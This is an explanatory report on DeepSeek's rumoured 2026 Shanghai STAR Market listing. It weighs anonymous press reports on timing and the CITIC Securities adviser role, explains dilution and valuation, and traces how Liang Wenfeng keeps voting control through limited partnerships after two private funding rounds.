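# DeepSeek's reported preparations for a stock market listing in 2026

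## DeepSeek and its funding before the listing reports

DeepSeek is an artificial intelligence company in Hangzhou, in eastern China. It develops large language models, the systems that chatbots run on, and lets anyone download and use them. Liang Wenfeng founded it in 2023 with money and computers from High-Flyer, a hedge fund he had started in 2015. From July 2026 onward, news organisations citing unnamed people reported that DeepSeek was preparing an initial public offering (IPO) in mainland China. In an IPO, a company sells shares to the public for the first time, and the shares then trade on an exchange.

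A listing would be a large change for DeepSeek. Until the spring of 2026 it had no outside shareholders, and in his few public remarks about investors, Liang mostly gave reasons for doing without them.

### Liang Wenfeng and High-Flyer

Liang (born 1985) studied artificial intelligence at Zhejiang University in Hangzhou. In *The Madness of High-Flyer*, an interview for the Chinese business outlet Waves, Yu Lili 于丽丽 (2023) wrote that Liang then moved into a cheap rented house in Chengdu and tried to apply AI in one field after another until he succeeded in finance. High-Flyer, which dates from 2015, is a quantitative fund, meaning that computer models choose its trades. By 2021 it was managing about 100 billion yuan.

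Such a firm earns its revenue from a management fee, which is a small percentage of assets each year whatever the result, and a performance fee, which is a larger percentage of any gains. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek founder Liang’s funds surge 57% as China quants boom* (2026) gave the most detailed public account of High-Flyer's possible fee income. High-Flyer managed more than 70 billion yuan, and its funds returned 56.6% on average in 2025. Li Minghong, an investment director at the Shanghai fund firm E Tiger, assumed fees of 1% and 20% and estimated that High-Flyer could have earned more than US$700 million in revenue that year. The arithmetic works if the funds held 70 billion yuan at the end of the year. The gain would then be about 25 billion yuan, producing about 5 billion in performance fees. Adding 0.7 billion in management fees brings the total to roughly US$800 million.

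The figure of 70 billion yuan for High-Flyer's assets is uncertain. In February 2025 a member of the firm's marketing department put them at just over 20 billion yuan, according to Yicai (2025), a Chinese financial news service. Growth of 56.6% would bring that to about 31 billion, and Bloomberg reported that High-Flyer had stopped taking outside money for its funds a few years earlier. The two figures may cover different High-Flyer entities. With the lower one, Li's fee assumptions give revenue nearer US$350 million. Both results are an outsider's estimates of revenue before salaries and tax, and neither shows how much money went to DeepSeek.

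The year 2025 was also unusually good for Chinese quantitative funds, which returned 30.5% as a group. In 2024 High-Flyer gave up its market-neutral products, which balance share purchases against bets on falling prices. Its main products now simply hold shares and try to beat an index. High-Flyer earns no performance fees when its funds lose money, so a laboratory that depends on its profits also depends to some degree on the Chinese stock market.

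### Who paid for DeepSeek

High-Flyer announced its move into large AI models in April 2023 and named the new organisation in May. The company was founded in July. Liang told Yu that he had created a separate company for the models because they had no direct connection with trading. The two companies still overlapped at first, and some of DeepSeek's early staff were on loan from High-Flyer.

Yu also asked where the research money would come from. Liang called High-Flyer "one of our funders" and said it had an adequate research budget. He added High-Flyer gave hundreds of millions of yuan a year to charity and could change that if necessary.

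High-Flyer's computers may have mattered more to DeepSeek than its cash. High-Flyer had spent about 200 million yuan on Firefly I, which had 1,100 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that train AI models). Two years later it raised its investment to 1 billion yuan for Firefly II, which had about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips. According to Yu, no more than five companies in China had over 10,000 GPUs in 2023, and a company was commonly thought to need that many A100s to train a large model from scratch. Liang put annual electricity and maintenance at about 1% of the hardware cost. Much of DeepSeek's early funding was therefore money that High-Flyer had spent in 2021, before DeepSeek existed.

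*Deepseek*, a translation of a later Waves interview by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, described the company as fully funded by High-Flyer and as having access to its computing clusters. The newsletter also reported a guess by the chip analyst Dylan Patel that DeepSeek had more than 50,000 of Nvidia's newer Hopper chips, far more than the 10,000 A100s it had acknowledged. Liang did not explain in either interview whether DeepSeek rented, borrowed or took over the clusters, or whether High-Flyer's money was a loan, a gift or a payment for work.

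High-Flyer funded DeepSeek but was not its registered owner. Exovera (2025), an analysis firm, printed an extract from the Chinese company register that lists two shareholders. Ningbo Cheng'en, a limited partnership, held 99% with a capital contribution of 9.9 million yuan, and Liang held 1% with 0.1 million yuan. The combined 10 million yuan would have paid for about one training run at the price Yu quoted in 2023, so most of the research money must have come from somewhere other than registered capital.

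Press accounts of the ownership differ. Fortune (2026) said DeepSeek was owned by the hedge fund company Zhejiang High-Flyer Asset Management. Dataconomy (2025), summarising a Wall Street Journal report, gave Liang 84% and people tied to High-Flyer the rest. The Journal's version fits the register better. If Liang held about 84% of the partnership, he would own about 84% of DeepSeek, with 1% held directly and 83% through the partnership. Fortune's wording is probably shorthand for High-Flyer's role as founder and funder.

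Liang holds a majority of High-Flyer, but other people own the rest, so all of the owners bear the cost when the firm buys a computer. When Liang buys DeepSeek shares with his own money, he alone bears the cost and owns the shares.

### What Liang said about investors and a listing

Liang had given only two media interviews by January 2025, both to Waves, according to *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*, a Reuters article on Fidelity's website. Those interviews are the best evidence of what he thought at the time.

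In May 2023 he was looking for other funders. He told Yu that he had talked to venture capitalists, who profit by selling their stakes in young companies. Many of them had doubts about paying for research because they needed a way to sell and wanted products on the market as soon as possible. He said it was hard to get financing from them with research as the priority. He also said that he probably could not find a commercial reason for the work if he had to, because basic research has a very low return on investment. But he expected to publish most of DeepSeek's results and thought that this "can be combined with commercialization".

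By July 2024 Liang sounded more confident. DeepSeek had just started a price war among Chinese AI companies, and he said it priced its models slightly above cost, neither subsidising them nor taking exorbitant profits. The interviewer mentioned media reports that High-Flyer planned to spin off DeepSeek for an IPO, so talk of a listing is at least two years older than the 2026 reports. In ChinaTalk's translation, Liang answered that there were no financing plans "in the short term". "Money has never been the problem for us", he said, adding that the problem was the American ban on shipments of advanced chips. He did not address the IPO itself. He also said that research would always come first, but that nothing stopped DeepSeek from building applications if it needed to.

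Investors approached DeepSeek after it became famous in early 2025. That February, the technology news site The Information reported that the company was considering outside money to pay for computing. A DeepSeek insider dismissed the report as a "rumor", according to Xu's *DeepSeek Source Denies Chinese AI Startup Is Mulling Outside Funding, Report Says* (2025). The Star's *DeepSeek focuses on AGI breakthroughs over quick profits* (2025) described the company as putting research ahead of quick financial gains. In March, the Wall Street Journal reported that Liang was turning investors away. Nover's *DeepSeek says no to outside investment* summarised the reason as a worry that outside money could change the models' open, free availability.

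Dataconomy quotes Liang as saying in a 2023 interview that he did not want to share control of his company. The sentence is not in the English translation of the 2023 Waves interview, and there is no sign of another interview from that year. The quotation is therefore poor evidence for his view, though he may well have held it.

Articles from 2026 tend to overstate how firm his earlier position was. A Chinese commentary, published in translation by the China newsletter Sinocism (2026), attributes to him the principle of "no fundraising, no IPO, no commercialization". Liu Xiaojie 刘晓洁 (2026), in *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？*, a Yicai article on DeepSeek's funding, reports that he said he was in no hurry to list and was not aiming at a listing. Liu's milder version is closer to what he told Waves. He had explained why investors did not suit DeepSeek and why it did not need them yet, but he had not promised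 never to go public.

A leaked transcript of a 2026 investor meeting suggests the same. The copy on the Chinese investment site Gelonghui, *梁文锋四小时投资者交流会实录全文*, carries a note that neither Liang nor DeepSeek has confirmed it. In the transcript, Liang says that the first few dozen employees never had a stock market listing in mind and would not have joined if they had. When an investor remarks that DeepSeek will surely have public shareholders one day, Liang replies that in the worst case, selling developers access to its models through the API might by itself support a listed company. If the transcript is genuine, Liang had by then thought about how a listed DeepSeek would make money.

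### New shares, dilution and valuation

A company can raise money by creating new shares and selling them. If an existing owner sells shares instead, that owner keeps the proceeds and the company receives nothing.

Take an invented company with 800 shares, of which the founder holds 600, or 75%. An investor agrees to pay 20 million yuan for 200 new shares, which works out at 100,000 yuan a share. At that price the 800 old shares are worth 80 million yuan. This is the pre-money valuation, the value put on the company before the new money arrives. Adding the 20 million gives the post-money valuation, 100 million yuan for 1,000 shares. The general rules are short:

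- post-money valuation = pre-money valuation + new money
- new investors' share = new money ÷ post-money valuation

The investor ends up with 20%. The founder still has 600 shares, but out of 1,000, so the founder's stake has fallen from 75% to 60%, which is called dilution. This reduces the founder's fraction of future profits and, if every share carries one vote, of the votes. It does not make the founder poorer on paper, since the 600 shares are worth 60 million yuan at the agreed price both before and after the sale.

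A founder can reduce the effect by investing in the round. If the founder in the example bought 100 of the 200 new shares for 10 million yuan, the founder would hold 700 of 1,000 shares, or 70%.

Press reports often quote a valuation without saying which kind it is, and the difference is large in a large round. A valuation is also a calculated figure rather than a sum anyone has paid. In the example, one investor paid 20 million yuan, and the 100 million yuan valuation comes from applying the price of that stake to the whole company.

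### What an IPO adds

An IPO works mostly like a private round, in that the company creates new shares, sells them and dilutes its existing owners. But in a private round the company negotiates with a handful of investors it has chosen, and they may wait years for a chance to sell. After an IPO, the public can trade the shares at a market price every trading day. Early investors get the exit that Liang talked about in 2023, usually after a waiting period, and employees can turn their shares or options into cash. The company can also sell more shares to the public later.

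In exchange, it has to publish a prospectus, which sets out its accounts, owners, risks and dealings with related businesses, and then report regularly while it stays listed. For DeepSeek, that would probably mean explaining its financial dealings with High-Flyer in detail for the first time. It would also have shareholders Liang had not chosen.

The reports about DeepSeek mostly concern the STAR Market, the Shanghai Stock Exchange's board for science and technology companies. The China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC) registers IPOs and supervises listed companies. The sponsor is the securities firm that prepares a company for listing, checks its disclosures and submits its application. Companies typically appoint a securities firm for pre-listing tutoring before they apply, according to TechNode (2026), a site that covers Chinese technology. China Newsweek 中国新闻周刊 reported in *不差钱的DeepSeek，冲刺上市？*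 (2026) that CSRC rules in principle require this supervised preparation to last at least three months.

According to Liu, word spread in April 2026 that DeepSeek was seeking outside money for the first time, and on 15 June the company-data service Tianyancha showed a funding round of 51 billion yuan. The round reportedly valued DeepSeek at more than US$50 billion, and its backers included the internet company Tencent and Liang, according to Global Times' *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round* (2026).

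## What unnamed sources told the press about venue, timing and advisers

Everything the press reported between July and November 2026 about a DeepSeek IPO came from unnamed sources. They said the company would apply around the end of 2026 and list in Shanghai in 2027, and that the Chinese securities firm CITIC Securities was preparing it for the listing. A handful of news organisations had their own sources. Many other outlets repeated their reports, sometimes without credit and sometimes with small but important changes.

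### The July reports

Bloomberg published its report on 14 July, and the Hong Kong Economic Journal 信報 retold it in *DeepSeek據報已籌備A股IPO 最快今年申請上市*. Bloomberg's sources said that DeepSeek had started preparing for a listing in mainland China and planned to apply before the end of 2026, so that its shares could start trading in 2027. One of them said the company was in contact with accounting and investment banking advisers. The sources also said that talks were still going on, that the timing could change, and that success would depend on the market and on DeepSeek's own results.

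*报道：Deepseek准备最快今年申请IPO*, published by Wallstreetcn 华尔街见闻, relayed a more detailed timetable from Bloomberg. DeepSeek was reportedly working with an accounting firm to finish its financial statements by the end of December, a requirement for applying, and planned to apply at the end of the year or early in 2027. The next morning, *DeepSeek传筹备IPO，中国AI头部公司融资狂飙*, on the Chinese technology site TMTPost, added that the exact date would depend on when the accounts were ready.

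In the Hong Kong paper's version, DeepSeek would apply in 2026, but in Wallstreetcn's, the application could slip into 2027. Bloomberg may have updated its article during the day, or the Hong Kong paper may have shortened it. The looser timetable is more believable, because a company that finishes its accounts in the last days of December has almost no time left to apply that year.

The Information followed with a report by Jing Yang, Qianer Liu and Juro Osawa late on 14 July, US Pacific time (the afternoon of 15 July in China). Three people with knowledge of the matter told the publication that strong revenue growth was helping DeepSeek raise a second private round and plan a possible offering in Shanghai in 2027. According to secondhand accounts of Bloomberg's report, its sources had mentioned only mainland China, which also has exchanges in Shenzhen and Beijing.

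The July news about the listing was mixed with news about that second funding round. According to Dina (2026), in *DeepSeek IPO looms as it chases a $71bn valuation*, the Financial Times first reported the fundraising, and Bloomberg's sources said DeepSeek wanted the private money before the IPO. Reuters also covered the round in July, but its summary of that report two months later mentioned the funding and a valuation of about 500 billion yuan, with no listing plan. The Reuters report is therefore weak support for Bloomberg's account of the IPO.

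### The South China Morning Post in August

The South China Morning Post reported on 26 August that DeepSeek was preparing for a potential IPO. The company could apply as early as the end of 2026 and was aiming to list in 2027, according to China Newsweek's summary of the report.

Those are Bloomberg's dates from six weeks earlier. The Post's report would show that the timetable had held through the summer only if the Post had asked its own sources rather than repeating Bloomberg. China Newsweek described neither the Post's sources nor any response from DeepSeek, so the report deserves little weight as separate evidence. Reuters offers no separate confirmation from August either, since its mid-September article mentioned its own reports from July and the week before, but none from August.

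### Reuters and the choice of CITIC Securities

In the most specific report, published on 9 September, Reuters cited two people familiar with the matter who said that DeepSeek had hired CITIC Securities to prepare an IPO on the STAR Market and wanted to begin the process in 2026. The offering's date, size and target valuation were undecided. Neither DeepSeek nor CITIC Securities immediately responded to requests for comment, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly hires CITIC Securities for Shanghai STAR Market IPO* (2026).

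The board and the name of the securities firm were new, but the date was vaguer than Bloomberg's. "Beginning the process" could mean submitting an application or starting pre-listing tutoring, which comes months earlier.

That same afternoon the 21st Century Business Herald, a Chinese business newspaper, checked the story with its own source, according to Wallstreetcn's *知情人士证实DeepSeek备战科创板IPO，中信已入场尽调*. The source confirmed the news and said that CITIC had begun due diligence, in which a securities firm examines a company's accounts, contracts and ownership before taking it public. The source added that the two sides had not yet signed a formal tutoring agreement. An article on the Chinese financial site JRJ, *传DeepSeek拟登陆科创板，聘请中信证券筹备IPO* (2026), also stated that tutoring had not started, without naming a source for this.

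Reports differ on whether DeepSeek had hired CITIC. China Newsweek, retelling the Reuters report a day later, wrote only that DeepSeek had been in contact with the firm, but Reuters repeated six days later that DeepSeek "had hired" CITIC. The softer wording is probably China Newsweek's own paraphrase, perhaps influenced by the Herald's report, which it also cited. Both accounts can be true if DeepSeek had picked CITIC and let it start work before signing the tutoring contract. In that case, DeepSeek could still have changed firms fairly easily.

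Tutoring usually takes at least three months, so DeepSeek had to sign the missing agreement by about the end of September to apply by the end of December.

The same JRJ article cited an unnamed source who said Liang hoped the proceeds of a listing would pay for stronger incentives to keep key employees and researchers. It reported that Luo Fuli had left for Xiaomi, Guo Daya for ByteDance and Wang Bingxuan for Tencent. It added that DeepSeek's employees had long held share options with no outside valuation to measure them by. According to StoneX's *DeepSeek IPO* (2026), a financial services firm's guide for investors, the Financial Times reported the same day that Liang was personally screening investors, partly to keep control and avoid governance complications before a planned IPO.

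### A first finance chief

In mid-September Reuters reported that DeepSeek planned to hire Yan Wentao as its first chief financial officer, citing two people who were not authorised to speak publicly. AsiaOne, a Singapore news site, republished the full report as *China's DeepSeek hires dealmaker as CFO ahead of possible IPO* (2026). DeepSeek and the parent of Yan's firm did not immediately respond, and Reuters could not immediately reach Yan.

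Yan (born 1991) was a partner at GL Ventures, the venture capital arm of Hillhouse Investment. Hillhouse was not an investor in DeepSeek. Zero2IPO, a Chinese publication on venture capital, lists DeepSeek's rival MiniMax among Yan's representative investments. MiniMax had already gone public by then.

AsiaOne's headline says DeepSeek is hiring Yan, but the article says only that it plans to. Yan had probably been hired by the end of the month. Liu wrote in November that Yan had started in the post in late September, but she cited no company statement or source.

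Reuters presented the appointment as a sign of DeepSeek's change from a research laboratory into a more conventional company. It fits an IPO plan well, since a CFO usually oversees the financial controls and disclosures that a listing requires. But DeepSeek had good reason to hire a CFO even without a listing, because it had just raised more than US$7 billion in its first funding round, much of it from outside investors, and was negotiating for more.

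### CITIC as adviser and investor

CITIC Securities and DeepSeek had taken part in the same IPO a month before the Reuters report. On 6 August the robot maker Unitree published the share allotment for its STAR Market offering. DeepSeek received 933,399 shares as a strategic investor, which gave it priority over other buyers in return for agreeing to hold the shares for 36 months. CITIC's investment arm also received shares, as a subsidiary of the sponsor, according to Zhang Xiaohui 张晓慧 (2026), in *DeepSeek、腾讯旗下资本获宇树科技战略配售*, an article for Beijing News. At the offer price of 150.80 yuan a share, DeepSeek's allotment cost about 141 million yuan.

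The same investment arm later bought into DeepSeek. In *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地*, an article for STAR Market Daily, Yang Xiaoxiao 杨小小 (2026) used company registration records to list the investors in the second private round. They hold their interest through Hangzhou Chengyan, a limited partnership that owns DeepSeek shares on their behalf and whose general partner casts the votes. CITIC's arm holds 7.6522% of the partnership, the same as an investment company of China Mobile. Only Tencent and the battery maker CATL, through three funds, hold more.

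Tencent holds 9.5653% of the partnership and, Liu reported, put about 10 billion yuan into the round. If CITIC paid the same price as Tencent, it invested about 8 billion yuan. Its indirect stake in DeepSeek would be about 1.3% if the partnership received all the shares DeepSeek created in the round.

If CITIC also becomes the sponsor, it will have to check DeepSeek's disclosures while its own group has billions of yuan at stake in the company. It would earn fees from the IPO and would probably also gain from a high share price. Such ties are not unusual. As the Unitree offering showed, a sponsor's subsidiary can buy shares in a STAR Market IPO that the sponsor handles, but CITIC's group invested in DeepSeek before any listing application and at a privately negotiated price.

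The stake does not prove that CITIC is advising on the listing. Yang's list also includes an investment company belonging to CICC, a rival securities firm, with 0.4783% of the partnership, and none of the reports names CICC as an adviser. CITIC's holding is 16 times as large, which suggests a much closer relationship, but the registration records cover only ownership. The evidence for CITIC's role in the IPO is still the word of Reuters' two sources and the Herald's source.

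### October and November

On 22 October The Wall Street Journal reported that DeepSeek had completed a private round of US$15 billion and was speeding up preparations for a potential Shanghai listing early in 2027. It cited people familiar with the matter, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly raises $15 billion ahead of potential Shanghai IPO* (2026). TechNode's short summary does not mention a comment from DeepSeek. StoneX noted in September that the Journal had already reported a plan to list in Shanghai in 2027, so the newspaper may since have narrowed the date to early that year.

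The US$15 billion is money from private investors, though headlines that also mention an IPO can make it look like the size of the offering.

On 19 November Liu repeated what she called market news that DeepSeek had engaged CITIC to prepare a STAR Market IPO, planned to submit its prospectus at the end of 2026 and aimed to list in 2027. She did not claim a source of her own. Her account seems to combine Reuters' reporting on the adviser with dates from Bloomberg or the South China Morning Post. The plan was still circulating in the Chinese press, but her account does not show that anyone had confirmed it again. If the dates still held, DeepSeek had about six weeks left to apply within the year.

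### The reports compared

In the table, a dash means that the available accounts of a report give no information on the point.

| Report | Unnamed sources | Venue | Filing | Listing | Adviser | Size of IPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg, 14 July | At least two people | Mainland China | End of 2026 or early 2027 | 2027 | Talks with accounting and banking advisers | – |
| The Information, 14 July | Three people | Shanghai | – | 2027 | – | – |
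| South China Morning Post, 26 August | – | – | End of 2026 at the earliest | 2027 | – | – |
| Reuters, 9 September | Two people | STAR Market | Process to begin in 2026 | Undecided | CITIC Securities, hired | Undecided |
| 21st Century Business Herald, 9 September | At least one person | STAR Market | – | – | CITIC Securities, in due diligence, no tutoring agreement | – |
| The Wall Street Journal, 22 October | People familiar with the matter | Shanghai | – | Early 2027 | – | – |
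| Liu, 19 November | "Market news" | STAR Market | End of 2026 | 2027 | CITIC Securities | – |

The reports about the venue became more precise without contradicting each other. Only Reuters and the Herald named Shanghai's STAR Market. The Information and the Journal support Reuters on the city but not necessarily on the board, since Shanghai also has a main board.

The dates are harder to reconcile. Bloomberg's sources said DeepSeek might apply in early 2027, while the Journal's expected it to list at about that time. Both can be right only if DeepSeek applies at the early end of Bloomberg's range and the exchange and the CSRC process the application within a few months. Perhaps the Journal's sources knew in October of a faster schedule than Bloomberg's did in July. Or "listing" in TechNode's one-sentence summary may also cover the application, in which case the two reports barely differ.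 Together, the dated reports support nothing more specific than a listing in 2027.

None of the reports gives a target valuation for the IPO, the amount DeepSeek wants to raise or the share of the company it would sell. Reuters' sources said the amount and valuation were undecided.

### Originals and repeats

Bloomberg, The Information, Reuters, the 21st Century Business Herald and The Wall Street Journal each appear to have had their own sources on the listing. Each either said how many people it was citing or added information missing from earlier reports. The South China Morning Post may also have had its own sources.

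If "people" means at least two, the five reports cite at least ten sources in total, but some may be the same person. Bankers, investors and employees often talk to more than one reporter, and the other four reports could all have relied on the three people who spoke to The Information, so the number of separate sources could be anywhere from three to ten or more.

At 15:08 on 9 September, in *传DeepSeek聘请中信证券筹备科创板IPO 计划今年启动IPO进程*, Zhitong Finance 智通财经 (2026) reported that DeepSeek had hired CITIC. It credited a WeChat account that covers start-ups, which had cited people familiar with the matter. Every point about the IPO matches the Reuters report, including the three undecided items. The account most likely translated that report without crediting it, so a reader who saw both could easily mistake the repeat for independent confirmation.

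A little over two hours later, JRJ carried a Gelonghui article, *DeepSeek据报筹备科创板IPO，中信已入场尽调* (2026). It began by crediting Reuters, then reported the due diligence and the unsigned agreement without crediting the Herald, so readers would have attributed those details to Reuters. This matters because the unsigned agreement is the best reason for caution about the word "hired", and it came from the Herald, which had a different source from Reuters.

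Articles that repeat these reports also introduce small errors. TechNode's *DeepSeek may file mainland IPO application this year* (2026), a summary of the Bloomberg report, says that the timeline could change because the discussions were private. Privacy is the usual reason for not naming a source, and the writer seems to have merged it with a separate sentence about timing. StoneX's September guide still listed appointing advisers among the things DeepSeek had yet to do, even though it cited a Financial Times report published the same day as the CITIC news.

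### How far to trust anonymous deal reporting

A report based on unnamed sources is good evidence that someone with access to the plan described it that way at the time. Reporters at large news organisations normally know who their sources are and how they got the information, even though readers do not. When several newsrooms publish compatible accounts over three months, the accounts are unlikely to have been invented. It is much harder for outsiders to judge how firm the plan is, whether Liang has made a final decision, or which parts are one adviser's working assumption.

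The reporters describe their sources only as people familiar with the matter or with knowledge of it. The sources' positions matter because an investor would probably know less than an executive or a banker. Yang reported that participants in the second round received little material about DeepSeek, and that investors who asked for better terms generally heard that there was nothing to negotiate. Some investors may have known about the IPO mainly from what DeepSeek or the fund managers told them while raising money.

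Many of the people who could have talked to the press stood to gain from news of a listing. The July reports appeared as the second round was starting and the September reports as it was nearing its end, and investors usually pay more for shares they expect to be able to sell. News of a listing could also persuade employees to wait for their options to become valuable. These incentives don't make the reports false, but they may have led sources to make the plan sound nearer or more certain than it was.

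According to the two Reuters articles, DeepSeek "did not immediately respond", which means only that it had not answered by the time of publication. A denial would not have settled much either, because DeepSeek was raising outside money little more than a year after the insider's denial of February 2025. The report the insider denied may have been wrong at the time, the insider may have been wrong, or DeepSeek may have changed its plans.

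Anonymous reporting on DeepSeek's other deals in 2026 has been fairly accurate. On 8 May The Information cited two people who said that the first round could reach 50 billion yuan and that Liang planned to be its largest investor. The round raised 51 billion, with Liang reportedly supplying about 20 billion. On 22 May two people told The Information that CATL planned to invest, and it became one of the backers. Reuters' report on Yan also seems to have come true within weeks.

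The sources were less accurate about amounts. In July, Bloomberg's sources said the second round would raise at least 10 billion yuan and possibly several times more, while The Information's sources put it at 50 billion. By November, the reported total was about 105.5 billion. The sources were right that a round was coming, but their figures were far too low because investor demand changed the plan along the way. An IPO also depends on the market, so its date and size are more likely to change than the choice of Shanghai.

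## Who owns and controls DeepSeek after two private funding rounds

DeepSeek's two private funding rounds are better documented than its IPO plan. As with the IPO plan, the amounts come from press reports that mostly cite unnamed people, but each round also changed DeepSeek's entry in the Chinese company register, so the reports can be checked. After both rounds, outside investors own just under a quarter of DeepSeek, and almost none of them can vote. Liang has an economic share of about two-thirds and appears to control nearly all the votes.

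### The June round

DeepSeek raised about 51 billion yuan in June 2026, and Liang was the largest investor. JRJ put his contribution at about 20 billion. Tencent paid about 10 billion, and CATL and its investment arm about 5 billion. The internet company NetEase, the online retailer JD.com and the investment firms Monolith and IDG Capital paid about 3 billion each. Two smaller investment firms, Loyal Valley Capital and Shixiang, paid about 1.5 billion each, and the state's National AI Industry Investment Fund added about 0.98 billion. These amounts total 50.98 billion yuan, so the list is probably complete. Outside investors supplied about 31 billion.

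In late May, DoNews, a Chinese technology news site, reported that DeepSeek planned to raise 70 billion yuan at a valuation of about US$45 billion. DeepSeek raised less than that, at a higher valuation.

Outside investors other than the state fund had to pay into a limited partnership that Liang manages. Accounts differ on whether Liang's own money also went into it. Tide News 潮新闻 (2026), in *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？*, wrote that all the money except the state fund's went into the partnership. JRJ, whose account the register supports, wrote this only of the outside investors.

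The partnership was Hangzhou Chengli, which Liu names as the first-round vehicle. Its Chinese name differs by one character from that of Hangzhou Chengyan, the second-round partnership, so the two are easy to confuse. It cannot have been Chengyan, which did not exist until 21 August.

### The second round

DeepSeek began a second round in mid-July. Dealmakers told the Chinese magazine Caijing that the company wanted 50 billion yuan at a pre-money valuation of about 500 billion (US$74 billion) and planned to sign the agreements in late August, according to JRJ. The round took about two months longer than planned and raised twice as much. Gonzalez (2026) reported in *China’s AI leader DeepSeek raises $15B* that DeepSeek had raised its target twice. The technology site IT Home cited the Securities Times's range of 100 to 105.5 billion yuan for the amount raised in *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权*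 (2026). Liu gave 105.5 billion as the final amount.

Liu attributed the increase to investor demand that far exceeded expectations. The Information instead attributed it to higher prices for advanced AI chips and DeepSeek's desire for reserves of computing power, according to *千亿融资落地！梁文锋隔离个人份额，31家机构入局DeepSeek* (2026), an article by the technology site Zhidx. Both explanations may be right, since DeepSeek needed willing investors and a use for the money.

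DeepSeek has not confirmed the total, but the register helps to test it. If Tencent paid the reported 10 billion yuan for its stake, the whole of Chengyan was priced at about 104.5 billion yuan. At that price, nearly all the other holdings Yang listed from the register work out to round sums.

| Main investors in Hangzhou Chengyan | Share of the partnership, each | Calculated investment, each (billion yuan) |
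|---|---|---|
| Tencent; CATL (three funds together) | 9.5653% | 10.0 |
| China Mobile; CITIC Securities | 7.6522% | 8.0 |
| Monolith | 7.1740% | 7.5 |
| Fund linked to the insurer China Life | 4.7826% | 5.0 |
| CPE; Loyal Valley Capital; Boyu Capital; Shixiang | 3.3479% | 3.5 |
| China Telecom; phone maker vivo; appliance maker Midea; Meituan's investment arm; Gaorong; Legend Capital | 2.8696% | 3.0 |
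| NetEase | 2.3913% | 2.5 |
| Chip designer GigaDevice; Trip.com affiliate | 1.4348% | 1.5 |
| Social media company Xiaohongshu; carmaker Geely | 0.9565% | 1.0 |

Investors usually commit round amounts, so the pattern is unlikely to be a coincidence. Yang separately reported 7.5 billion yuan for Monolith's fund. The state AI fund again invested outside the partnership, and at the same price its new shares cost about 0.98 billion yuan. This brings the total to 105.5 billion yuan, the top of the reported range.

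JD.com invested in June but is not listed among Chengyan's partners. It may have skipped the round or joined through someone else's fund. The partnership has 31 outside investors, but some pool money from many others. Yang traced the money in Monolith's fund to 13 listed companies, including the video site Bilibili, the drinks chain Mixue and Zijin Mining.

Liu reported that state capital supplied as much as 27% of the round. The investors most likely to count as state capital are China Mobile, China Telecom, CITIC Securities, the China Life fund, two investors linked to CICC and the national AI fund. Together they supplied about 27 billion yuan, or 25.6% of the round. Adding a fund linked to the chipmaker SMIC, which has large state shareholders, brings the share to 27.2%. Liu did not explain the 27% figure, which depends on what counts as state money. At 27% of the round, state investors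 would have bought about 4.7% of DeepSeek.

### What the investors agreed to

The investors in both partnerships have no votes in DeepSeek. JRJ reported that the June investors received priority access to financial information and a priority right to invest in later rounds. That right seems to have had some value, because a person close to the second round told Yang that the June investment firms had priority for places in that round. Monolith, IDG, Loyal Valley and Shixiang invested again.

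DeepSeek could set such terms because it had more willing investors than it needed. It refused to negotiate and vetted the people behind the funds. Yang described one investor whom several fund managers wanted as a client but DeepSeek rejected. Some industrial companies had to invest through a venture capital fund, which then invested through Chengyan. They are therefore two steps removed from DeepSeek's shareholder register and have to pay a fund manager. Other potential investors considered the taxes and fees and decided to wait.

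At least one state investor stayed out because its rules barred it from joining such a structure. The national AI fund is the only outside investor that holds its DeepSeek shares directly, and it has voting rights. There is no public explanation for this arrangement. The fund may have had similar rules, or DeepSeek may have wanted a state shareholder on the register.

Many investors wanted more than a return on their shares. Yang reported that most industrial investors hoped to work with DeepSeek, that some internet platforms in the round would do business with it, and that many investors took part partly to support Chinese AI.

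### The register since 2023

A Chinese company's registered capital is the amount its shareholders have formally committed to contribute, and each shareholder's percentage is normally a share of that amount. DeepSeek's registered capital is mainly a way of counting shares, since it totals only about 20 million yuan, while investors have paid more than 100 billion yuan.

DoNews' *梁文锋任职16家企业* (2026) gives the increases in the total during 2026. *梁文锋股权被稀释！深度求索工商变更落地* (2026), by the Sichuan outlet Chuanguan News, lists all five shareholders after the 17 November change. These figures are enough to calculate each shareholder's contribution over time when combined with the 2023 extract that Exovera printed and the holdings DeepSeek disclosed in August.

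| Date | Total (million yuan) | Ningbo Cheng'en | Liang directly | Hangzhou Chengli | Hangzhou Chengyan | National AI fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | 10.000 | 9.900 | 0.100 | – | – | – |
| April 2026 | 15.000 | 9.900 | 5.100 | – | – | – |
| July 2026 | 16.447 | 9.900 | 5.100 | 1.402 | – | 0.046 |
| 17 November 2026 | 19.919 | 9.900 | 5.100 | 1.402 | 3.439 | 0.078 |
| Share in November | 100% | 49.7020% | 25.6041% | 7.0364% | 17.2650% | 0.3925% |

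Cheng'en, the partnership that owned 99% of DeepSeek in 2023, still holds its original 9.9 million yuan of registered capital. Its share has halved only because others have added capital. Chengli and the national AI fund hold all the capital added in July, which confirms that the June investors entered through Chengli.

Headlines about the increase in Chengyan's own registered capital to 3.44 billion yuan can be misleading. The investors' part of that figure is exactly 1,000 times Chengyan's registered capital in DeepSeek, so it too appears to be a way of dividing up shares. The investors seem to have paid about 30 times their part of the registered capital.

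### How Liang controls the votes

Tencent, for example, invested in the second round as a limited partner in Chengyan, so it contributes money and stays out of management. The general partner, Hangzhou Chengce, casts Chengyan's votes at DeepSeek shareholders' meetings. Liang owns 99% of Chengce and Tao Sha owns 1%, according to JRJ, so Liang can decide how Chengce votes.

Liang's 99% of Chengce lets him direct all of Chengyan's 17.2650% of the votes, because a majority owner decides for the whole company. The percentages in this chain would be multiplied only to calculate a share of profits. Chengce is also the general partner of Chengli, which gives Liang another 7.0364% of the votes.

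A general partner can control a partnership while contributing almost no money. Before the investors joined, Chengce had provided 5,000 of the 6,000 yuan contributed to Chengyan, or 83.33%. Chengce's share then fell to 0.0001%, as Zhidx reported, but it remained the managing partner. Liang himself left the partnership on 17 November, according to *超30家公司入股梁文锋旗下企业，中信证券、兆易创新在列* (2026), an article by the financial news service Jwview. He gave up a contribution of about 1,000 yuan but kept his control.

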